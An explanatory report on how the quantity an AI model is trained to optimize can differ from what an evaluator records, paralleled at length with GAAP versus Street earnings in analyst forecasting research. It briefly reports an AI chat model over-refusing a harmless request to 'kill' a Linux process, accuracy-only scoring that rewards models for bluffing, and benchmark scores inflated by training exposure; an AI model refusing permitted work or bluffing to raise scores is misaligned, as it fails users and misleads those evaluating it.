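# When a model optimizes one quantity and its evaluator records another

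## What does it mean for a training target and an evaluator's record to differ?

Developers train an AI model to raise or lower some quantity, and an evaluator later tests the model and records a quantity. The two quantities often have different definitions, even when they share a name such as "accuracy". A reader who misses this can mistake a difference between definitions for a fact about the model.

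Company earnings raise the same problem. Firms publish profit figures that they define themselves, alongside the figure that US accounting rules require. Financial analysts forecast one or the other, and data firms choose which figure to compare with the forecasts. Accounting researchers have studied these choices for more than twenty years, and some reached wrong conclusions because they checked forecasts against a profit figure that the forecasters were not trying to predict.

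In this report, the intended quality is what people want to know or obtain, such as honesty or useful skill. The training target is the quantity that training rewards a model for increasing or reducing. The recorded measure is the quantity an evaluator computes and records for the model. Both the target and the measure only approximate the intended quality. A mismatch occurs when they differ in what counts as success, which items count, or how results are summarized.

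### How a reward shapes a model, and how a benchmark produces a score

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then apply reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes answers to a question, a program gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-reward answers more probable. Over many rounds, the model tends toward whatever earns reward.

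In mathematics and programming a program can often check the answer directly. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the training target for that case as an average of averages:

maximize E₍ₓ,ₐ₎ [ E_y r(y, a) ]

Here x is a problem, a is its reference answer, y is the model's response and r is the reward. Suppose r is 1 when the response agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. The inner average is then the probability that the model solves problem x on a single try, and the outer average is the mean of that probability over all the training problems. Actual rewards can have more parts. According to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, the developer DeepSeek combines a reward for accuracy with a reward for format, so a model trained this way is also rewarded for its formatting, which a test of correctness alone doesn't measure.

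For the many tasks that have no reference answer, developers collect human judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes the usual procedure. People compare answers to the same request, the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher number, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers. The imitation is rough, and Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically agree with 60 to 75% of human choices that were not in their training data.

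A benchmark, by contrast, does not change the model. It consists of a fixed set of questions, a way of grading the answers and a rule for combining the grades into a score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers drew six answers to each question, removed the model's reasoning, and had another model compare each final answer with a reference and return yes or no. An empty answer scored zero. The share of correct answers is the simplest score such a test can yield, but the researchers had to make many decisions before computing it. For instance, they kept only 136 of the 315 groups of related questions they started with.

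### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

One difference is between the training target and the intended quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the reward model as a potentially imperfect proxy for what people prefer, and notes that optimizing hard against such a proxy can make the resulting model worse. Lambert and Calandra recount a well-known case in which Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a computer program), as though the request concerned a living creature. Training had rewarded caution, and the model was cautious even though the request was harmless.

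The subject here is the other gap, between the training target and the recorded measure. Both quantities are defined, so anyone with the two definitions can compare them line by line without first settling what honesty or skill is. Lambert and Calandra's term "objective mismatch" is broader and covers the links among the reward model, the trained model and the evaluation.

A training target can match an evaluator's measure even when both differ from what people want. If a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and an evaluator scores the same kind of questions in the same way, the target and the measure agree. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under such scoring a reply like "I don't know" is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Both scores can reward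 bluffing, and comparing them will not reveal it. A target can also be closer to what people want but differ from the evaluator's measure. This happens when a developer deducts points for wrong answers because they hurt its users, while the evaluator still counts only correct ones. The developer's model may then score below a model that guesses.

Evaluators have a related problem, which is that a recorded measure can differ from the quality they intended to measure. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines it in a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. That habit also hides the mismatch with training, because readers are less likely to check the test's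 rules when "78% on this test under these rules" is reported as "good at mathematics".

### Three ways the quantities can differ

A training target and an evaluator's record can differ in what they count as success. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions, getting 24 right and 76 wrong, while a second answers only 40, getting 22 right and 18 wrong. The first model is ahead on accuracy, 24 to 22. If a point is subtracted for each error, the same answers give the first model −52 and the second +4. A developer that trained the second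 model with a penalty for errors got the behaviour it trained for, but an evaluator who records accuracy will report that the model is slightly worse.

A training target and an evaluator's record can differ in which items they include. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software tasks, and evaluators have often left some of them out. Epoch AI, a research group, drops 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Such removals can be sensible and still affect the score. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%. On the full 500, it would score between 71.6%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.2%, if it solved them all. Training sets can also leave tasks out. If a developer trained only on tasks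 that run offline, the target would not cover tasks that need a network, but a benchmark might.

How results are summarized. The questions in Kelly and colleagues' test come in families of four close variants. The five best models gave the right answer on a single try 96% to 98% of the time. When the researchers required sixteen correct answers out of sixteen, four tries at each of the four variants, the same models averaged 85.8%. Both figures describe the same set of answers. (If every try at every question had a 97% chance of success, independently of the others, a run of sixteen would succeed only about 61% of the time. The errors therefore cluster on a minority of questions, which neither figure shows by itself.)

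The reward formula above corresponds to the single-try figure, so an evaluator who records something else introduces a mismatch even when the questions and grading are identical. One common alternative, pass@k, gives the model k tries at each problem and counts it as solved if at least one succeeds. Earlier experiments found that reinforcement learning raises success on the first try, but that the model from before that training solves more problems when k is large, so whether the training appears to have worked depends on k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) attributes this pattern to training moving probability toward the strategies that work most often and away from rarer ones that alone solve certain problems.

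### One forecast, two errors

Public companies in the United States must report profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). In its rule *Form, order, and terminology*, still in force in August 2026, the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), presumes that financial statements filed with it are misleading if they depart from those principles, unless it has provided otherwise. Profit computed under these principles is called GAAP earnings and is usually stated per share.

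Companies may also publish non-GAAP measures. The SEC's staff guidance, *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), explains that these add amounts to the most comparable GAAP figure or exclude amounts from it. For example, a company might exclude the cost of closing a factory, arguing that it will not close one every year. Two companies can exclude different items under the same label, so their figures may not be comparable, according to the guidance.

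Analysts, mostly at brokers and investment banks, forecast a company's earnings before it announces them, and data providers collect the forecasts. After the announcement, the provider records an actual, the realized figure it will compare with the forecasts. The forecast error is the actual minus the forecast. LSEG, the current owner of I/B/E/S, one of the best-known of these databases, explains in *IBES Actuals* that the reported result is adjusted to the basis most contributing analysts use. *The Roles of Data Providers and Analysts* (Bochkay, Markov and colleagues, 2022) uses the term Street earnings for the actuals that providers distribute. The company produces its own non-GAAP figure separately, but the two often match closely enough that researchers frequently substitute one for the other, as *Disentangling Managers' and Analysts' Non-GAAP Reporting* (Bentley, Christensen and colleagues,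 2018) points out.

Suppose an analyst forecasts that a company will earn $1.00 a share before one-off costs. The company earns $1.02 on that basis, but it also has one-off costs of $0.20 a share, so its GAAP earnings are $0.82. The forecast error is +$0.02 on the basis the analyst used, so the analyst was slightly too cautious. If the error is calculated from GAAP earnings instead, it is −$0.18, and the analyst looks badly over-optimistic. The 20-cent difference between the two errors comes entirely from the one-off costs, which the analyst never set out to predict.

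Bochkay and colleagues describe a real case in which the item was a gain. In the third quarter of 2016, analysts expected, on average, that Fifth Third Bank would earn $0.40 a share. The bank reported GAAP earnings of $0.65, including $0.22 of gains that the analysts had not anticipated. Thomson Reuters, which then ran I/B/E/S, excluded the gains and recorded $0.43 as the actual earnings.

| Case | Actual used | Actual | Forecast | Forecast error |
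|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | Before one-off costs | $1.02 | $1.00 | +$0.02 |
| Invented company | GAAP | $0.82 | $1.00 | −$0.18 |
| Fifth Third, 2016 | Without unexpected gains | $0.43 | $0.40 | +$0.03 |
| Fifth Third, 2016 | GAAP | $0.65 | $0.40 | +$0.25 |

The recorded figure depended on the provider's procedure. Until September 2009, Thomson Reuters waited to see how analysts treated an unexpected item before it recorded the actual. Most brokers covering Fifth Third adopted $0.65 after the announcement, so under the old procedure the recorded actual would have been $0.65 and the surprise eight times as large. The Fifth Third figures also show that a mismatch can go in either direction, since a forecast looks too high against GAAP when it omits a cost and too low when it omits a gain. In practice the omitted items are mostly costs. In *GAAP versus The Street*, Bradshaw and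 Sloan (2002) found a very strong bias toward Street figures that exceed GAAP earnings.

### Who corresponds to whom

| Earnings | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Model |
| Company | AI developer |
| Data provider | Evaluator |
| Error against the definition the analyst was forecasting | Training target |
| Error against the actual the provider recorded | Recorded measure |
| The analyst's skill at forecasting | Intended quality |

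The analyst and the model both produce work that others score, and both aim at a particular definition of success. The company and the developer both have a stake in the published number and some power over its definition. The data provider and the evaluator record the number. The parallel covers who defines what but not what is predicted, since analysts forecast the company's own profit, whereas a model answers questions that usually have nothing to do with its developer.

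The roles of developer and evaluator also overlap more in AI, because developers test their own models and publish the scores at release, as if a company recorded the official result for its own quarter.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI evaluation has no mandatory baseline like GAAP in accounting. When a company reports its own profit figure, a GAAP figure exists for the same quarter, and readers can reconcile the two item by item. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 essay whose author also wrote OpenAI's public critique of SWE-bench Verified, traces how Anthropic's method on that benchmark changed. The company ran 489 tasks with three tools for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then all 500 without the planning tool for Claude 4. It averaged over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and 5 again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI meanwhile stayed with its 477 tasks. The full set of 500 could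 serve as a baseline for the task count, but there is no standard for the number of trials, the tools or the amount of reasoning.

Even if a common baseline existed, an outsider often could not work back to it. IBM Research, which helped assemble a collection of about 230,000 evaluation results, reports in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that model providers disclosed important settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, less than a quarter of the time. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, notes that the international standards body ISO is still developing a standard for evaluating language models, and that only checklists are available for now.

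A second limit is that analysts, unlike models, have some say in the definition used to judge them. The provider follows the majority of analysts, and one who disagrees can publish a different actual in the next report. If training taught a model to decline doubtful questions and the evaluator scores every refusal as an error, the model loses the points. Only its developer can negotiate, by selecting tasks and tools or abandoning a benchmark. OpenAI abandoned one in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, where it also urged other developers to stop reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

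Finally, evaluation scores feed back into training. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms. A milder version of this occurs in earnings forecasting. Bochkay and colleagues found that after Thomson Reuters changed its procedure in 2009, analysts' own calculations of actual earnings moved closer to the provider's. But an analyst who adopts the provider's definition is still forecasting the same company, whereas a developer that selects by benchmark score ends up with a different model. The feedback can bring the training target closer to the recorded measure without bringing the model closer to the intended quality. OpenAI said it dropped SWE-bench Verified for this reason, because rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training and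 no longer meant that it had become better at developing software.

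## How do companies, analysts and data providers decide which costs count in earnings?

For the fourth quarter of 2001, the American telephone company AT&T announced earnings of $0.05 a share from continuing operations. Under GAAP it had lost $0.39 a share. Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman (2003), in *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings*, break the difference down as follows. ("Pro forma" was then the usual name for non-GAAP earnings.)

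| AT&T, fourth quarter of 2001 | Dollars per share |
|---|---|
| Earnings the company announced | 0.05 |
| Special items, mainly severance pay in a restructuring | −0.18 |
| Other exclusions, such as losses on investments and on the sale of businesses | −0.26 |
| GAAP earnings | −0.39 |

AT&T put the $0.05 in the headline of its press release, described the excluded costs briefly on the fifth page and printed a GAAP income statement on the seventeenth. The consensus forecast, which a data provider computes from analysts' separate forecasts, was $0.04. Yahoo Finance compared it with only the $0.05, so AT&T appeared to have beaten expectations by a cent. I/B/E/S recorded $0.05 as AT&T's actual earnings.

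The comparison made sense only if analysts had left similar costs out of their forecasts, which no rule required. Companies, analysts and data providers arrive at a shared definition by influencing one another, and much of this happens before the results come out.

Bradshaw and Sloan found that the gap between GAAP and Street earnings had widened steadily since 1985, and they estimated that Street earnings were 17 to 21% higher by the fourth quarter of 1997. Doyle and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal count for the second quarter of 2001, in which 300 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had left some expenses out of the profits they announced. These exclusions accounted for 60% of adjusted profit.

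### Companies start before the results come out

Data providers follow the basis that most analysts use, and analysts have to choose that basis before they know the result. Christensen and colleagues (2011) point out in *Do managers use earnings guidance to influence street earnings exclusions?* that this makes it too late, by the day of the announcement, for a company to redefine the costs that analysts foresaw. A manager who wants analysts to leave out a cost has to reach them earlier, usually through guidance, a company's own public forecast of its results.

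Christensen and colleagues compared firms whose managers gave guidance during the year with firms whose managers did not. They looked separately at special items, which are classed as unusual or non-recurring in the accounts database Compustat, and at the recurring costs that analysts also left out. Among firms with no special items the year before, analysts excluded almost all of the current year's special items when managers gave guidance, and a significantly smaller share when they did not. Managers may simply have been informing analysts about unusual costs, since the previous year's accounts contained no sign of them.

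The result for recurring costs is harder to explain that way. Analysts excluded more of these costs when managers gave guidance, even after the researchers controlled for how well the costs predicted later performance. Managers choose whether to give guidance, so firms that give it may differ in other ways. The researchers modelled that choice to reduce this problem, but the model corrects only for the differences it includes.

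A company can also steer analysts without stating an adjusted profit target. In 2009, Harley-Davidson's chief financial officer told analysts that restructuring would cost between $160 million and $190 million over two years. That day's press release called these "one-time charges". The company did not forecast a non-GAAP profit, but an analyst could easily tell which cost it considered exceptional.

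Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu (2025), in *Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance*, use this example and measure how common the practice is. They tracked forecasts of 14 kinds of cost or gain, from legal charges to stock compensation, by companies in the S&P 1,500, an index of large, mid-sized and small American firms, between 2005 and 2021. Firms gave explicit non-GAAP guidance in 36.9% of quarters. In another 26.4%, they forecast at least one of the 14 items but gave no explicit non-GAAP figure.

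Analysts were 9.4% more likely to revise the exclusions in their forecasts when a company gave only implicit guidance, and some began to exclude items for the first time. They responded more strongly when the company also gave an explicit non-GAAP forecast. Companies may still prefer to give only implicit guidance, because Kolev and colleagues found that firms that relied on it were less likely to receive letters from the SEC questioning their non-GAAP figures. It also spares managers from committing to a profit target they might miss.

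### Analysts and data providers do not always agree

If analysts accepted whatever managers proposed, Street earnings and company-defined earnings would be the same. Bentley and colleagues tested this by building the first large collection of managers' own figures. They wrote a program to search American companies' earnings announcements, collected 115,370 quarterly observations from 2003 to 2012, and compared them with I/B/E/S.

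The non-GAAP figures from managers and I/B/E/S usually matched. But I/B/E/S had no corresponding non-GAAP figure for 17% of those that managers published, and 23% of the non-GAAP figures in I/B/E/S came from quarters in which managers had not published one. When both sources had a figure, the two differed 4% of the time.

I/B/E/S was more likely to give a non-GAAP figure where managers gave none if the company had made a temporary gain, which managers have little incentive to remove from their profit. Managers were more likely to give a figure where I/B/E/S gave none after a new accounting rule made companies count employees' stock compensation as an expense. Bentley and colleagues conclude that I/B/E/S leaves out the more aggressive company figures. Researchers who had used I/B/E/S as a substitute for managers' figures had therefore underestimated how aggressive managers were.

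Such open disagreement has since become rarer. *A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to 2023 and counted who provided a non-GAAP figure when at least one side did.

| Who provided a non-GAAP figure | 2003–2012 | 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and analysts | 66.6% | 74.1% |
| Analysts only | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| Managers only | 13.6% | 5.4% |

Ashby and colleagues regard the fall in the last row as an improvement, because figures that only managers provide had been the least reliable. But the same fall would occur if analysts had become more willing to accept what managers proposed. Tests of the excluded costs against later performance, described below, give some support to this less favourable explanation.

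The data provider also has influence, starting with which forecasts it includes in the consensus. *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check* describes how I/B/E/S removes some forecasts. The underlying research, by Kaplan, Martin and Xie, found that I/B/E/S is more likely to remove optimistic ones. Suppose four analysts forecast $0.98, $1.00, $1.02 and $1.20, for a mean of $1.05. Without the highest forecast, the mean is $1.00. A company that earns $1.02 would then beat the consensus by two cents instead of missing it by three.

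Removing the forecasts benefited the company, but the remaining consensus was also more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues explain that companies give I/B/E/S information that helps it identify poor forecasts. A company has to deal with I/B/E/S every quarter, which probably discourages it from pointing to forecasts that are merely inconvenient.

### What happened when Thomson Reuters changed its rule

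The provider's second decision is what to record as actual earnings. This is simple when analysts foresaw every large cost, since the provider can treat each cost as they did in their forecasts. But if a company announces a lawsuit settlement that nobody expected, the provider can't tell from the forecasts how analysts would treat it.

Until September 2009, Thomson Reuters waited in such cases for analysts' reports and adopted the treatment most of them used. From October, its staff instead calculated every actual earnings figure on the same basis as analysts' forecasts from before the announcement, and so immediately excluded every unexpected item. If analysts later settled on a different treatment, Thomson Reuters issued a second figure for use in future comparisons.

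The company made the change while merging I/B/E/S with First Call, another forecast database it owned, so the timing probably had nothing to do with how analysts were treating unexpected items in 2009. Bochkay and colleagues treated the change as a natural experiment because the data provider had altered its definition on a known date while analysts and companies carried on as before. The case is also useful for thinking about AI evaluation, where an evaluator can change a scoring rule just as abruptly.

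A simple comparison of the years before and after 2009 would not isolate the effect, because computers became faster and a financial crisis ended in the same period. Bochkay and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change among announcements that the new rule affected and subtracts the change among announcements that it did not:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

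The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the change, and the researchers found that they had moved roughly in parallel in the years before it.

Their sample covered 142,915 quarterly announcements by 5,758 companies from 2005 to 2019. I/B/E/S does not label unexpected items, so the researchers inferred them. They counted an announcement as affected if it contained any of eight items that Thomson Reuters had listed as commonly unexpected, such as a large restructuring charge or a write-down of goodwill (the premium a company paid for a business it bought). About 45% of the announcements contained at least one of these items.

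Before the change, Thomson Reuters took about 6.1 hours longer to publish an actual for an affected announcement than for a comparable unaffected one. Afterwards, that extra delay disappeared. The average wait for affected announcements fell from around 2,800 minutes (almost two days) to less than 200. The wait for unaffected announcements also fell sharply, by about half as much, which suggests that some announcements with unexpected items were misclassified as unaffected. Such errors make the estimated effects too small.

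**Prediction.** The researchers next asked how much cash a company's operations brought in over the following year for each dollar of Street earnings in the current quarter. A dollar of earnings that recurred in full every quarter would correspond to four dollars of cash. Their regression coefficients imply the following figures:

| Later cash flow per dollar of Street earnings | Before | After | Change |
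|---|---|---|---|
| Affected announcements | $0.765 | $0.920 | +$0.155 |
| Unaffected announcements | $1.185 | $1.070 | −$0.115 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +$0.270 |

Street earnings had been about 35% less predictive for affected announcements, and the new rule closed most of that gap. The rule was crude, since it excluded everything unexpected, but on average it did better than analysts' case-by-case decisions. If analysts had been good at telling lasting items from temporary ones, the rule would have made the figure worse by discarding their judgement.

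The new rule also affected how analysts calculated past earnings. Subtracting an analyst's forecasts for the other three quarters from their full-year forecast gives their figure for the first quarter. In about 72% of cases, at least one analyst's figure differed from the provider's by a cent or more. This share fell by four percentage points for affected announcements relative to the others.

Forecasts of the next quarter also improved. Relative to the unaffected group, the average error fell by 9.45% of its sample mean, and dispersion, the spread among analysts' forecasts, fell by 5.94%. Part of the drop in error could have come from how it was measured. The researchers compared forecasts with the actuals that Thomson Reuters published, and the new rule applied to those actuals too. An actual that omits everything analysts failed to foresee will tend to be closer to their forecasts, even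 if they forecast no better than before.

Two other results suggest that analysts' behaviour did change. Forecasts moved closer to one another, which can happen without a change in the actual. The gains were also concentrated among the analysts who would previously have published before Thomson Reuters did. After the change, more than 99% of forecasts came out after Thomson Reuters' figure, so these analysts could use it.

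Share prices also absorbed the news from affected announcements sooner, and Bochkay and colleagues attribute 27.7% of that improvement to analysts publishing their forecasts earlier. The main results held when the researchers used keywords in press releases to identify unexpected items, and when they left out the financial crisis. As expected, randomly assigning announcements to the two groups produced no effect. The researchers could not rule out every change in what companies disclosed after 2009, though they found no sign that press releases had become easier to read.

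### Testing whether an excluded cost matters

Companies defend exclusions as a way to show how the business is really doing. Doyle and colleagues quote an Amazon spokesperson who said that results that exclude some costs gave better insight into the company's fundamental operations than the bottom line did. The SEC's chief accountant criticized such results as "earnings before the bad stuff".

Researchers can test the companies' argument by checking whether excluded costs predict later profits or cash flows. If a cost really is a one-off, it should not predict them. A company that closes only one factory will have a bad quarter and then recover, but for a company that closes a factory every year, a high closing cost this quarter is a sign of more such costs later.

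Doyle and colleagues applied this test to 143,462 company quarters from 1988 to 1999. They estimated an equation of this form:

later cash flow = a + b₁ × Street earnings + b₂ × exclusions + controls

The controls were sales growth and accruals, the part of profit that does not correspond to cash received or paid in the same quarter. Growth matters because expanding companies tend to spend cash. Companies also often record a cost in one quarter and pay it in another, so without the accruals control, exclusions would be linked to later cash even when the excluded cost was a genuine one-off.

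Over the following three years, each dollar of Street earnings was associated with $7.90 more in operating cash flow, and each dollar of exclusions with $3.33 less. The excluded costs therefore helped predict future cash flow, since b₂, the coefficient on exclusions, would be zero if they were irrelevant.

The average combined two kinds of excluded cost with very different relations to later cash flow. Special items, such as restructuring charges, had almost no relation to it, as companies claimed. Each dollar of other excluded costs was associated with $6.42 less cash over three years. These other costs recurred nearly as regularly as the earnings that companies presented as their core business.

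Investors took only part of this into account. In the three days around an announcement, share returns were lower for companies with larger exclusions, but not by nearly enough. Doyle and colleagues calculated the return from buying shares in the tenth of companies with the lowest other exclusions and betting against the tenth with the highest. It averaged 29.9% over three years and was positive in 10 of the 11 years in which they formed these portfolios. If share prices had fully reflected the excluded costs on the day of the announcement, this strategy should not have worked.

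The study used I/B/E/S actuals in place of companies' own figures. To check this substitution, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen press releases from the fourth quarter of 1999, and 48 of them displayed the I/B/E/S figure prominently. Bentley and colleagues later found that I/B/E/S omits the more aggressive figures, so the substitution probably made companies look more careful than they were.

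The test shows whether a cost is relevant to the future, but not why a manager excluded it. It also measures outcomes in cash. Employees' stock compensation uses no cash, so it can recur every quarter and still pass, even though it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Later researchers therefore usually run the test twice, once with cash flow and once with operating earnings.

### Evidence in favour of exclusions

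Bochkay and colleagues summarize a large body of research finding that Street earnings are more informative than GAAP earnings about a company's future performance, and that share prices respond more to Street earnings. This evidence varies in strength. Share prices show which figure investors use, but investors can be misled. Some studies found that Street earnings predict later Street earnings better than GAAP earnings predict later GAAP earnings. Doyle and colleagues object that a company could make its earnings perfectly predictable in this sense by reporting six dollars every time.

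A better comparison measures how well each part of GAAP earnings predicts an outcome that the company did not define. Ashby and colleagues did this for 2013 to 2023. Each dollar of non-GAAP earnings was associated with $2.56 more operating cash flow over the next year, and each dollar of excluded costs with $0.27 less. When the outcome was operating earnings, the amounts were $2.84 and $0.64. Non-GAAP earnings were therefore between 4.4 and 9.4 times as persistent as the excluded costs.

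Asking how much weight an excluded cost deserves reconciles this evidence with the critical findings of Doyle and colleagues. GAAP earnings equal adjusted earnings minus exclusions. Forecasting from GAAP earnings therefore gives a dollar of exclusions the same weight as a dollar of adjusted earnings (a weight of 1), while forecasting from adjusted earnings alone gives exclusions a weight of 0. The regressions estimate this weight from the data as b₂ divided by b₁, ignoring the minus sign.

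| Study and period | Outcome over the next year | b₁, adjusted earnings | b₂, exclusions | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle and colleagues, 1988–1999, all exclusions | Operating cash flow | 2.698 | 1.120 | 0.42 |
| Doyle and colleagues, 1988–1999, other exclusions only | Operating cash flow | 2.795 | 2.185 | 0.78 |
| Ashby and colleagues, 2013–2023, all exclusions | Operating cash flow | 2.556 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
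| Ashby and colleagues, 2013–2023, all exclusions | Operating earnings | 2.838 | 0.638 | 0.22 |

For exclusions as a whole, the weight is below one half, so ignoring them is a smaller mistake than counting them in full. For the recurring costs in the second row, the GAAP treatment is more accurate. No row supports a weight of exactly 0 or 1, so anyone forecasting a company's performance should look at both figures.

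Ashby and colleagues applied one method to both of their periods and found that exclusions had become worse, with the persistence of excluded costs more than doubling from 2003–2012 to 2013–2023. The fall from 0.42 to 0.11 is not evidence of improvement, because the two studies used different controls and different sources for adjusted earnings.

### What companies leave out now

One likely reason is that companies have changed the kinds of cost they exclude. In 2003, 68% of managers' non-GAAP figures left out recurring items and 56% left out non-recurring ones. By 2023, those shares had risen to 89% and 72%. The median amount excluded, counting both kinds, also doubled from $0.11 a share in 2013 to $0.22 in 2023, and the recurring part rose from $0.06 to $0.13.

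To find out what these items were, Ashby and colleagues read the announcements of 50 randomly chosen companies for every other year. These were the most common exclusions from 2013 to 2023:

| Excluded item | Share of company quarters |
|---|---|
| Amortization of intangible assets (spreading the cost of things like patents and brands over several years) | 38.5% |
| Restructuring | 34.6% |
| Stock compensation | 34.3% |
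| Costs and gains related to acquisitions | 29.7% |
| Infrequent tax items | 26.9% |

Another 38.5% of company quarters contained an exclusion too unusual to have its own category, which makes companies even harder to compare.

The percentages are approximate because they come from about 300 observations, all from fourth quarters, when companies make many of their year-end adjustments and write-downs. Restructuring charges may be less common in the rest of the year. Amortization and stock compensation, the items that best explain the shift toward recurring costs, are less likely to depend on the season. In the earlier period, the largest typical exclusions after goodwill write-downs were tax items, changes in fair value, early repayment of debt and legal settlements. In the later period, they included stock compensation and amortization, each at a median of $0.08 a share.

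Analysts have moved in the same direction. In the earlier period, the costs that analysts excluded had little relation to later performance, so Bentley and colleagues saw analysts as a check on managers. Ashby and colleagues found that from 2013 to 2023, excluded costs did predict later performance, even when analysts and managers both provided a non-GAAP figure, and more strongly when only analysts did. Costs excluded when only managers provided a figure were still the strongest predictor of later operating earnings. For later cash flow, the difference between managers alone and analysts alone was not statistically significant. The growing agreement between the two groups is therefore partly due to analysts accepting exclusions that they would once have resisted.

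### Exclusions as a way to reach a target

A company that falls a cent short of analysts' consensus forecast can sometimes make up the difference by excluding one more cost from its non-GAAP earnings. Doyle, Jennings and Soliman (2013), in *Do managers define non-GAAP earnings to meet or beat analyst forecasts?*, report evidence that managers do this. Managers can also reach a forecast by adjusting accruals, cutting spending on real activities, or talking analysts into forecasting less, but the result held after the researchers controlled for all three.

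They also found that managers excluded more expenses when their balance sheets left less room to adjust accruals, as one would expect if managers treat the two methods as substitutes. This pattern is harder to explain if exclusions depend only on the nature of a cost, although companies with strained balance sheets may also have more unusual costs.

Such behaviour can coexist with the finding that adjusted earnings are informative on average, because most exclusions may be reasonable even if those that turn a narrow miss into a narrow success are suspect. Many researchers treat this pattern as a warning sign, but it can mislead in individual cases. For example, AT&T beat its forecast by one cent after excluding $0.44 of costs, but the forecast was also on an adjusted basis, so the GAAP loss was not the right comparison.

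Exclusions may influence which costs a company takes on. *Implications of Non-GAAP earnings for real activities and accounting choices* reports that managers with a history of publishing non-GAAP earnings act as if the excluded expenses mattered less. They make more and larger acquisitions, invest more overall, and are more likely to restructure and to write down assets when they have a choice. The cause could run the other way, since a company that plans many acquisitions has a good reason to start excluding their costs. After a significant change in accounting rules, companies that reported non-GAAP earnings were less likely than others to alter their restructuring activities. This offers a partial check on the direction of cause, because it suggests that the GAAP figure had less influence on their decisions.

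## What goes wrong when a forecast is checked against a different definition?

Share prices already reflect the profit investors expect, so they move mainly when a company earns more or less than that. Accounting researchers measure this reaction with the earnings response coefficient, the change in share price that accompanies an earnings surprise of a given size. Many have compared the coefficients for GAAP and Street earnings to learn which figure investors rely on.

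A surprise is the actual value minus the forecast, so both must follow the same definition. In *Another Look at GAAP versus The Street*, Cohen, Hann and Ogneva (2006) worked out what happens when the definitions differ, and showed that a well-known change in investors' behaviour during the 1990s came largely from a data provider's change of definition.

### How a mismatch shrinks an estimate

Let F be the true surprise in Street earnings, as a percentage of the share price. Let R be the return, meaning the percentage by which the share price moved around the announcement, minus the movement of the whole market. The response coefficient b is the slope of the line that best fits R to F across many announcements:

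b = cov(F, R) / var(F)

The covariance in the numerator measures how closely the surprise and the return move together, and the variance in the denominator measures how much surprises vary. If b is 2, a surprise worth 1% of the share price goes with a return of 2%.

Now suppose that analysts leave restructuring costs out of their forecasts but the data provider includes them in the actual. Call the excluded items e. They are usually negative, because most of them are costs. The surprise that a researcher calculates is then

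measured surprise = (Street earnings + e) − Street forecast = F + e

and the estimated coefficient is

estimated b = cov(F + e, R) / var(F + e)

If e is unrelated to both F and R, it adds nothing to the numerator. It does add its own variance to the denominator, so

estimated b = b × var(F) / (var(F) + var(e))

If the true surprise has a variance of 1 and the excluded items have a variance of 0.6, the estimated coefficient is 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the true coefficient. A true coefficient of 2 would appear as 1.25. Collecting more announcements does not help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of 1.25 more precise.

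Only variation in the excluded items causes this shrinkage. If these items reduced every company's earnings by 0.5% of its share price, every measured surprise would be too low by that amount. Analysts would look too optimistic on average, but the slope would still be correct.

Suppose the provider then corrects the problem by leaving restructuring costs out of its actuals. The error disappears and the estimate rises 60%, from 1.25 to 2. A researcher who did not know about the correction would conclude that investors had begun to react much more strongly to Street earnings, although their behavior had not changed.

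### How I/B/E/S changed its actuals in the early 1990s

Until the early 1990s, the actual earnings that I/B/E/S recorded often included items that analysts had left out of their forecasts. I/B/E/S then changed its procedures so that the recorded earnings would cover the same items as the forecasts.

Bradshaw and Sloan found that the response to Street earnings grew relative to the response to GAAP earnings in the 1990s. They suggested that companies might have been excluding more of their nonrecurring costs, which would make Street earnings more informative, or that investors might have become fixated on a flattering number. They also knew from asking I/B/E/S that the break in their data coincided with the company's redefinition, but they did not work out how much of the trend the redefinition could explain.

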